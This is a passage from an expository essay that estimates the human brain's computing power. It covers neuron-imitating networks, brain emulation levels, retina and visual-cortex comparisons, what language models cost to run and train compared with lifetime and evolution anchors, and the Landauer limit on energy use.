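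The figure of 2 × 10^21 is probably too high. Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper bound, because their training might have missed a smaller one. They trained the network to predict the cell's voltage as well as its spikes, although most other neurons receive only the spikes. Multiplying by 10^11 also treats every neuron as a large cortical cell, but most are far smaller, like those in the cerebellum.

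On the other hand, the neuron came from a rat. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares models of human and rat cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. Networks of every depth tested predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell, likely because the human cell has a larger and more complex dendritic tree and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. An estimate of the computation needed to model a rat neuron could therefore be too low for a human one.

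The size of the network needed to imitate a neuron measures how hard the neuron is to predict, which may be very different from how much useful computation it does. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing neurons directly by teaching a single neuron a task that a 7-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons do far more than simple models allow. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could do it.

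### What the tree shape of dendrites implies

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason to expect dendrites to add only a little computation. Much of what they do seems to be adding up the inputs on a branch and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. Because branches join as they approach the cell body, there can't be more of these sums than inputs.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing 1 FLOP for each addition and a generous 10 FLOP for each nonlinear rule. A point model needs 1,000 FLOP for the additions and 10 for the rule, or 1,010 in all. Now suppose that the inputs arrive on ten branches of 100 each:

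- Each branch needs 100 FLOP for its additions and 10 for its rule, so the ten branches need 1,100.
- The cell body adds up the ten results and applies a final rule, which takes another 20.

The branched neuron takes 1,120 FLOP in total, only 11% more than the point neuron, although it can respond to combinations of inputs that the point neuron can't distinguish. Each branch adds 11 FLOP. Even a separate branch for every input would add only about 11 times the point neuron's total.

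The argument's weakness is that it compares the two models over a single time step in which every input needs an addition, whereas Carlsmith's estimate for the whole brain counts an addition only when a spike arrives. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, needs an average of one addition per millisecond. If a program also has to recalculate 100 branches every millisecond, the branches will take at least a hundred times as much work as the additions. The brain's total could still fall within Carlsmith's range. For 10^11 neurons with 100 branches each, at 10 FLOP per branch per millisecond, the branches would need 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range.

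Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted found the tree argument persuasive, and some thought a few extra compartments per neuron would be enough. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was sceptical. Spikes that travel backwards through the dendrites also complicate the argument, because they let the cell body influence the branches.

### Smaller networks for the same neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues had thought a smaller network might exist, and Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) found one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. They used the same data but gave their model a structure closer to a neuron's. It has about 20 internal quantities that fade at different rates, much as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. A small network with one hidden layer updates these quantities every millisecond from their previous values and the incoming spikes. The model therefore carries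 its state forward instead of recomputing it from a long stretch of past input, as the original convolutional network did.

They compared models by the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts:

| Model | Parameters | Score for predicting spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple point neuron (leaky integrate-and-fire) | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| Smallest successful model, with branches | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
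| Standard version with branches | 8,104 | above 0.991 |
| Version without branches | about 53,000 | above 0.991 |
| Convolutional network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10 million | 0.991 |

The versions with branches add up the synaptic inputs on each stretch of dendrite before applying a nonlinearity, which is the structure Amodei described. Predictions got worse when Spieler and colleagues assigned inputs to branches without regard to their positions on the real tree. Models without a nonlinear step also did badly. A point model of this neuron therefore misses part of its behavior, but a few thousand more parameters are enough to capture it.

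The saving in computation is probably of a similar size. Carlsmith's calculation for the convolutional network amounts to one multiplication and one addition per parameter per millisecond. At that rate, a model with 8,104 parameters needs about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s, and modelling 10^11 neurons needs about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This is over a thousand times less than the first estimate, but still 16 times the top of Carlsmith's range. This rough figure treats every neuron as a large cortical cell.

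All of these models imitate another simulation, which may itself be wrong. In tests on real neurons, researchers usually inject current into the cell body and predict the resulting spikes. Carlsmith cites a review in which simple models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes from pyramidal cells. But this method bypasses the dendrites, so the results can't show whether dendrites matter.

It is also unclear how accurate the predictions need to be. Izhikevich and a colleague found that changing a single spike in a large simulated network changed the whole firing pattern within half a second. If real brains are equally sensitive, the exact timing of most spikes can't matter much, because people can think even though random noise constantly shifts spikes. A circuit of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and their relatives also tolerates considerable variation. Models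 with one compartment per cell can reproduce its rhythms, and very different settings for the cells and synapses give nearly the same rhythm. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that most such models still fail to capture how smoothly the circuit changes between modes of activity.

### How much detail an emulation would need

Brain emulation sets a stricter standard than matching what a brain can do. In 2008 Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg published a roadmap for it, *Whole Brain Emulation*, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They listed eleven levels of detail and estimated the computing power and memory needed to run a human brain in real time at eight of them:

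| Level | What the program represents | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 | Individual spiking neurons | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
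| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9 | Also where those complexes are in the cell | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" gives no FLOP/s figure for levels 1 and 2, which represent whole brain regions or functions, or for level 11, which represents quantum effects.

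The figures are rough even as orders of magnitude. For level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP for each, and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s rather than the stated 10^18. The large jump to level 5 comes from dividing each neuron into 10,000 compartments and recalculating each one 10,000 times per second. At 1,000 FLOP per calculation, one neuron needs 10^11 FLOP/s.

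The experiments on the layer 5 cell suggest that running a level 5 emulation might take much less computing power than this. The simulated cell was a level 5 model, and Beniaguev and colleagues found that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it imitated. Researchers might therefore need detailed models only to find out what each type of neuron does, and could then run simpler ones. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly expected the first emulations to use more detail than later ones, because nobody would yet know what could safely be left out.

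The roadmap followed a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where invited experts in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology discussed whether emulation was feasible. In an informal poll, most participants thought that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6, which corresponds to 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought that parts of the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. People who accept such an invitation probably take emulation more seriously than most of their colleagues, so the poll is weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general believed.

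Emulation at any of these levels also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. This means that at some level of detail, a simple rule can summarise how the finer processes affect the larger ones. Computers have this property, so a programmer can predict what a program will do without tracking the current in each transistor. Turbulent fluids lack it. If brains also lack it, an emulation would have to model them at the smallest scale.

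### What large simulations have shown

The number of neurons in a simulation says little about how realistic it is. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated as many neurons and synapses as there are in a human brain, using only 27 ordinary processors. Djurfeldt and colleagues followed in 2006 with far fewer but more detailed neurons, and Frye and colleagues in 2007 with simple neurons that ran at close to real speed. Sandberg and Bostrom collected the details of all three:

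| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Computer time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11, simple | 10^15 | 27 processors at 3 GHz | 50 days |
| Djurfeldt and colleagues, 2006 | 22 million, with 6 compartments each | 11 billion | IBM Blue Gene | 5,942 seconds |
| Frye and colleagues, 2007 | 8 million, simple | about 50 billion | IBM Blue Gene, 4,096 processors | 10 seconds |

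Izhikevich's simulation used about 3.5 × 10^17 processor clock cycles for each simulated second. If each cycle did around one useful operation, running the model in real time would have taken about 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second. Some of this computation was needed to regenerate the connections, which would not fit in memory.

Real programs can need far more computing power than the arithmetic suggests. The machine that Djurfeldt and colleagues used had a nominal speed of 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which Sandberg and Bostrom divided by the number of neurons to get about 0.5 million FLOP/s each. But the simulation ran almost 6,000 times slower than a brain, so it would have needed a machine of about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 3 billion per neuron, to run in real time. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Some of the original machine's capacity probably stood idle while processors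 waited for data.

Better programming can reduce the waste. Frye and colleagues got within a factor of ten of real time partly by bundling all the spikes that one part of the machine had to send to another. In 2009, an IBM group's simulator, C2, did work at a synapse only when a spike arrived.

Researchers have since moved from specialised supercomputers to graphics chips (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a single GPU can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, and large clusters have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain with simplified neurons. It estimates that simulating a mouse neuron requires 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, using models that represent the neuron as anything from a single point to five compartments. A whole mouse brain then needs about 0.1 petaflop/s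 and 1 to 2 terabytes. Nvidia's recent Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough for this, but its 288 gigabytes of memory could hold less than a third of the model.

With the same computation and memory per neuron, simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. The requirements could be higher if human neurons have more synapses or need more detailed models. The 2025 report identifies memory and the speed of connections between chips as the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains, ahead of arithmetic.

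A successful run of one of these simulations shows that a certain machine can run a certain model at a certain speed, but it does not show that the model thinks. The builders of the early simulations chose the number of neurons to fit the machine and drew the differences between neurons at random, because they had no scan of a real brain to copy. The amount of computation a run uses also does not show how much computation thinking requires. A different program might do the brain's tasks with far less, and a model that leaves out something essential might never do them, however fast it runs.

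### Worms and flies

Computing power can be of little help when data are missing, as with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons by the usual count. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of their connections, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, after some fifteen years of work. Even at the 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron that Carlsmith calculated for the rat cell, simulating all the worm's neurons would take only about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what the V100 chip from the previous section can do.

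Yet in 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on a simulated worm called OpenWorm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system. The map shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much of what a modeller needs to know about how they behave. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes several of the gaps:

- Most of the worm's neurons probably don't spike. They send graded signals, and researchers have measured the electrical behaviour of only a small subset of its ion channels. OpenWorm's builders had to estimate the rest from other animals.
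- Nobody has recorded at least 90% of the neurons at the same time. One large dataset covers about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 moving worms, at fewer than two images per second.
- The wiring does not reliably predict where signals go. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the responses of others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The results often differed from what the map implied, because many signals travel outside the synapses.

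Worm models have still improved. OpenWorm can reproduce basic crawling, although for most of its history the simulated body sent no sensory signals back to the neurons. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, connects the nervous system, body and surroundings in a loop, and it reproduces simple responses to sensory input and the worm's zigzag path. Another group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Those networks had no body and did not account for what the worm was sensing or doing.

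Researchers have mapped the connections of the whole adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Models that combine this wiring with fairly simple simulated neurons have correctly predicted how neurons respond and which circuits take part in feeding and grooming. But the models cover only a small part of what a fly does and, like most brain models, largely omit neuromodulators.

Maps of mammalian brains are much less complete. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Any simulation with as many neurons as a human brain therefore has to use wiring that its builders generated from statistics.

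In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom did not foresee how much the lack of data would matter. They saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate, and they expected computing power and funding for scanning to be the main limits on large simulations. The 2025 report treats the lack of data as a more basic limit than hardware, and recommends that researchers measure wiring, activity and chemistry in the same individual worms, fish and flies. With a model that closely matched one of these animals, researchers could remove one kind of detail at a time and see when the model stopped reproducing the animal's behaviour. This would be a far better guide to how much detail a brain model needs than a poll of workshop participants.

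## Evidence from machines that do part of the brain's work

Researchers can also estimate the brain's computing power without modeling neurons. They take a machine that does the same job as some part of the brain and divide the FLOP/s it uses by that part's share of the brain. If a program using 10^12 FLOP/s matches 1% of the brain, the whole brain's work should take about 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It avoids the dispute about how much cellular detail matters, but it works only if the machine and the tissue do the same job and the rest of the brain resembles that part.

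### Moravec's retina estimate

Moravec chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot-vision programs already did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, calculated as follows:

- About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image.
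- A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 10^8.
- The retina handles about ten images per second, which makes 10^9 instructions per second.
- The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which makes 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

This comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. Moravec thought that was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. The estimate assumes very efficient programs that imitate the combined behavior of about a thousand neurons.

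The result depends strongly on the method of scaling up from the retina. Moravec later recalled that his estimate in the 1980s used the number of neurons and came to 10^13. He switched to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the total tenfold. Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure for volume to be a fair measure, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, and that evolution can replace a few large neurons with many small ones that use the same amount of energy and material.

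Even the volume of the retina is uncertain. If the brain is 100,000 times as large as the retina, the retina's volume is 0.015 cubic centimetres, but Sarpeshkar's dimensions give 0.4. With Sarpeshkar's figure, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's method gives 4 × 10^12 instructions per second for the brain.

The figure for the retina itself is probably too low, because edge and motion detection are only part of what the retina does. According to Carlsmith, it also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to the level of light, and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that he expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate, so the main doubt is how much these other functions would add.

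### Networks that predict the retina's signals

A stricter test of whether a machine does the retina's job is to compare its output with recordings from real retinal cells. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) reports that convolutional networks predicted these cells' responses almost as well as the cells' own variability allows, and much better than simpler models. The review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) reports that deep networks are still the most successful models of the retina, and that they seem to need at least three layers to model its responses to moving natural scenes.

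These networks need far more arithmetic than Moravec's edge detectors. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019) describes one trained on recordings from salamanders. Its first layer applies eight filters to the image, and each filter combines 15 × 15 pixels at 40 successive moments, or 9,000 numbers. Each filter fits in 36 × 36 positions on a 50 × 50 pixel image. The first layer therefore takes about 93 million multiplications, each with an addition, and the second layer takes another 5 million. The total is about 200 million FLOP per frame, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s at 100 frames per second.

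That agrees with the figure Carlsmith obtained from Stephen Baccus, one of the network's builders. The cells whose output the network predicts share nearly all of this computation, so the amount per cell depends on the number of cells. A typical experiment records about ten cells, which makes 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s each. If the same network could serve 2,500 cells, one for each pixel, each would need only about 10^7 FLOP/s. Carlsmith used the second figure, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for a million nerve fibres, ten thousand times Moravec's estimate. A different network, which Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells in 2017, needs about 10^8 FLOP/s. If every fibre required its own copy of that network, the retina would need 10^14 FLOP/s.

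Carlsmith scaled all three retina estimates up to the whole brain:

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the salamander network's 10^13 | From the primate network's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
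| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

The resulting estimates of the brain's computing power span eight orders of magnitude. Most of the disagreement is over how much computing power it takes to do the retina's work, where the estimates differ by a factor of 100,000. The rest comes from how that figure is scaled up to the whole brain.

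The networks probably use more computation than the retina's job requires. Their builders wanted accurate predictions and had little reason to limit computation. For the single cortical neuron described in the previous section, a later model matched the first network with about a thousandth of the parameters. Carlsmith pointed out that some object-recognition programs process much larger colour images, with about 150,000 input values, ten times per second using about 10^10 FLOP/s. That is half what the salamander network uses on its 50 × 50 image, although recognising objects involves finding edges and much more.

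The networks do not yet do everything the retina does. The salamander network's predictions had a correlation of just over 0.7 with the recorded responses, while the retina's responses to repeated showings of the same scene had a correlation of 0.8 with one another. Researchers trained both networks on a narrow range of black-and-white scenes, but an artificial eye would have to work in everything from starlight to noon light.

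The retina may also not be typical of the brain. It probably changes less with experience than the cortex does, and it has fewer connections and less feedback. It also has to be thin and transparent enough for light to pass through. If learning and feedback take a lot of computation, a cubic millimetre of cortex may do more than a cubic millimetre of retina. Bostrom argued in 1998 that the cortex more likely does less, because evolution has presumably optimised edge detection, a low-level task, more than higher thought. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that there was nothing particularly simple about the retina, which probably has about a hundred cell types. Nobody has measured the difference, so evidence from the retina can't show which of two estimates is right when they differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

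### The visual cortex

Carlsmith compared the cortex itself with EfficientNet-B2, an object-recognition network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category is among the network's top five guesses about 95% of the time, roughly as often as for a person who tried the same test. The network uses 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

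Networks of this kind resemble the visual cortex in some ways. Their early layers detect edges at different angles, as does V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Cadena and colleagues found in 2019 that a network trained to classify images accounted for about half of the predictable variation in the responses of monkey V1 neurons to pictures.

But the picture explains only a small part of V1 neurons' activity. In the same recordings, it explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons, and in those neurons it explained 28% on average. If the network predicts half of that picture-driven variation, this suggests that it accounts for about 7% of the variation in V1's firing (½ × 28% × ½), though that figure doesn't measure how much of V1's work the network does. In mice, V1 neurons also respond to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is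 in a maze.

Carlsmith therefore had to guess what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes to classifying images, and how much larger the network would have to be to match people fully, since people recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object and cope better with unusual views.

| Guess | Share of capacity used | Increase in network cost | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
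| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In the middle row, the visual cortex holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so 1% of the visual cortex is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. The enlarged network needs 10^12 FLOP/s, and dividing by that fraction gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

The choice of machine task matters as much as these guesses. EfficientDet-D7, which also locates each object, takes 300 times as much computation per image. Using it instead would raise the estimate in every row more than a hundredfold, unless locating objects also uses a larger share of the cortex. Carlsmith doubted that this share has a true value, and compared the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He took the results only as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17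 is not much too low.

### Drexler's petaflop machine

The engineer Eric Drexler trusted this kind of comparison more. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he asked whether a machine of 1 petaflop/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, already exceeds the brain. For each of several tasks, he compared the fraction of the machine needed to do the task at human speed with the fraction of the brain's current activity that a neural system would need to do it. Dividing the second fraction by the first gives the machine's advantage over the brain.

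| Task | FLOP/s at human speed | Share of the machine | Assumed share of the brain | Machine's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ten images per second | 10^10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Translating one sentence per second | 10^11 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |

An advantage of 100 to 1,000 puts the brain at 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP/s. Moravec's retina estimate, which Drexler used as a cross-check, gives an advantage of 10. Kurzweil had made a similar estimate in 2005 from a program that locates sounds. The program used 10^11 calculations per second for a job that Kurzweil attributed to 0.1% of the brain, which implies 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

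Drexler's assumed shares of the brain are his own judgments, but his conclusion doesn't require them to be accurate. If the brain exceeds a petaflop/s, the equivalent of this speech transcription must take less than a millionth of its activity, roughly the share of 86,000 neurons. Classifying the images would then have to take less than a hundred-thousandth, and translating the sentences less than a ten-thousandth. Drexler found it implausible that all of these shares are so small.

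These estimates could all be small because the machines leave out the hard part of each job. A person who transcribes or translates speech usually understands it, while the translation system Drexler used had only a very limited representation of meaning. He tried to allow for this by counting only the brain activity needed for vocabulary, grammar and idiom, but nobody knows how to separate that from understanding. His measure of brain activity also leaves out forming long-term memories, which any estimate of sufficient computing power has to include.

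### What language models cost to run

Large language models do a much wider range of work, so there is less need to guess which small part of the brain a machine replaces. They write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token takes about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, per parameter in use.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 with its parameters open to the public, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It therefore needs:

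- 2 × 37 billion = 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token
- 7.4 × 10^10 × 50 = 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 50 tokens per second, about ten times as fast as most people read

This is less than half of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and about 1/270 of his central figure of 10^15. The calculation leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. It also leaves out the computation needed to process the text the model reads. Multiplying the total by ten to allow for both would still leave it near the bottom of the range.

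Memory is the harder requirement. At one byte per parameter, a machine serving a single user must hold 671 gigabytes and read 37 of them for every token, which comes to about 1.9 terabytes per second.

By December 2026 the best models could do far more than DeepSeek-V3. They had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still failed at many research tasks that would take a person an afternoon. Their developers do not publish parameter counts, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for these models. A model with ten times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 would need 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s to run at the same speed.

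These models often reason at length before they answer, which makes a job take longer but does not raise the FLOP/s. At 50 tokens per second, DeepSeek-V3 produces 1.44 million tokens in eight hours of continuous work and uses about 10^17 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform nearly 300 times as many operations in that time.

Running many copies at once raises the total FLOP/s. A team of 100 agents, each with ten times DeepSeek-V3's active parameters, would need 3.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and about 2,700 such agents would need 10^17. A result that required a large team is therefore poor evidence that a single model's FLOP/s would have been enough to produce it in the same time.

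None of these figures can be taken as enough computation to match a brain, because the models cannot yet do everything a brain can. For example, DeepSeek-V3's parameters do not change while it runs, so it cannot learn lasting new skills. The models' successes still make it less likely that human-level work requires very large amounts of computation. If the best models run on roughly 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, anyone who thinks human-level work needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s has to explain why the remaining tasks should take at least a hundred times as much computation as proving hard theorems.

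One possible answer is that tasks people find hard simply suit computers. Carlsmith's example is multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which takes a person a lot of mental effort and a computer one operation. Vision and movement come easily to people, perhaps because evolution has devoted large, efficient circuits to them, so matching people at these tasks may take the most computation.

### Learning over a lifetime

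The same comparison is possible for learning. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would do about 10^24 FLOP by age thirty. Carlsmith's full range gives a total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, because the program also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Other models have used similar or larger amounts:

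| Model or comparison | Training computation in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Human brain over thirty years, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Largest training runs of 2025, by outside estimates | above 10^26 |

The largest training runs have therefore used at least a hundred times as much computation as the central estimate for a human lifetime, and they match or exceed the highest estimate. The models are also trained on far more text than any person takes in. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would take in about 330 million in thirty years, and DeepSeek-V3's training text was tens of thousands of times larger. People learn from more than words, but they clearly need fewer examples to learn a language.

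Training can still take much less calendar time than human learning. Drexler calculated that at 1 petaflop/s, the image and speech systems in his comparison would take hours to train, and the translation system, which would need about 10^21 FLOP, would take about twelve days. A child takes months or years to learn the corresponding skills.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons like these in 2020 to forecast when AI would transform the world. As the research group Epoch AI explains, Cotra treated the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence. It was unclear what should count as the brain's training, so she considered six possibilities. One, the "lifetime anchor", counts the computation a brain does from birth to age 32. Another, the "evolution anchor", counts the computation in all animals' nervous systems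 since the first neurons.

The evolution anchor is much larger. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reports that Cotra arrived at a median of 10^41 FLOP by assuming that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average animal had the computing power of a nematode worm. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, this is around 3,000 FLOP/s per animal. The total is about 17 orders of magnitude more than PaLM's training used, and Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10%. Ahuja and Schmidt revised the estimate in 2023 and put its upper bound at 2 × 10^40 FLOP, which is still far more than any training run has used.

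The main objection to the lifetime anchor is that a newborn's brain is already the product of evolution, so a randomly initialised network might need much more training to reach the same point. But evolution can have passed on only a limited amount directly. Moravec noted that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. The genome can specify a general layout and rules for learning, but most individual connection strengths have to come from development and experience.

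The evolution anchor, by contrast, overestimates the search required, because engineers who can calculate how to improve each parameter should not need to repeat evolution's whole process of random variation and selection. Yet the figure is too low in one respect, because it includes only the nervous systems. Evolution tested them in the real world, which a program that copied the process would also have to simulate.

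According to the summary in *Bio Anchors*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that Moravec's forecasts had failed because they ignored the computation needed for training, and that the right comparison for it lies somewhere between a childhood and the whole of evolution. That range spans about 17 orders of magnitude, so it is little help in predicting when a machine might be powerful enough.

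Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judged that this date no longer seemed plausible, although most of the assumptions that critics had attacked had held up. No training run has come close to 10^41 FLOP, so models did not need that much computation to gain their current abilities. But they learned from text written by people, so they got some of the results of evolution without repeating its search.

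## Upper bounds from the brain's energy supply

The estimates in the last three sections depend on knowing what neurons do or on finding a machine that does the same work. The brain's energy supply provides a check that requires neither. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and the laws of physics require any computer to release a minimum amount of heat when it discards information. Together, these facts limit how much information a brain can discard each second. Carlsmith used this limit to argue that about 10^21 FLOP/s should be more than enough to match the brain. The limit rests on well-tested physics, but converting it to FLOP/s is much less secure.

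### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A computer has to store each bit in something physical, such as a particle that can sit in either of two wells. Suppose the computer resets this memory by moving the particle to the right-hand well, whichever well it was in. The reset reduces the memory's possible states from two to one.

The entropy of a memory is Boltzmann's constant k (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) times the natural logarithm of the number of states it could be in. Halving that number lowers the entropy by k ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At absolute temperature T, they must therefore absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum is called the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who proposed it in 1961.

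Computers erase bits even in ordinary calculations. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Unless the computer keeps a record of the inputs, it loses information. The same is true of OR and most other basic gates. NOT is an exception because its input can be worked out from its output.

The principle also resolved an old puzzle. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later known as Maxwell's demon, that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones. This would create a temperature difference that could drive an engine, apparently violating the second law of thermodynamics. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, credit Charles Bennett with showing in 1982 that the demon could in principle gather and store its information without dissipating energy.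 But it must erase its memory before it can repeat the process, and on average this takes at least as much energy as the sorting gained. Some philosophers of physics have disputed the principle, though most physicists accept it.

### Experimental tests

The first direct test came half a century after Landauer's paper. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer’s principle linking information and thermodynamics*, used a laser to hold a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre wide, in one of two wells, so that its position stored one bit. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead towards the right-hand one and raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead with a fast camera and calculated the heat from its movements. Individual runs sometimes released less than kT ln 2, because random thermal motion helped move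 the bead. The average heat over hundreds of runs fell as the researchers slowed the process, and levelled off at the limit.

Other groups have since approached the limit with electrical circuits, nanomagnets and quantum systems. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory made from a tiny vibrating beam, which came within 1% of the limit when erasure took about 100 times as long as the beam needed to settle. For slow erasures, the energy used above the limit is inversely proportional to the time taken. A brain or computer that has to erase bits quickly must therefore use more energy than the limit.

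The minimum of kT ln 2 per erased bit strictly applies to a memory whose two states are physically alike. Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2016), in *Erasure without work in an asymmetric, double-well potential*, used two wells of different shapes to erase a bit with less work than that on average. An uneven memory doesn't let a continuously running machine go below this minimum, because the machine has to restore the memory's starting condition before each new use, and the second law applies to the whole cycle.

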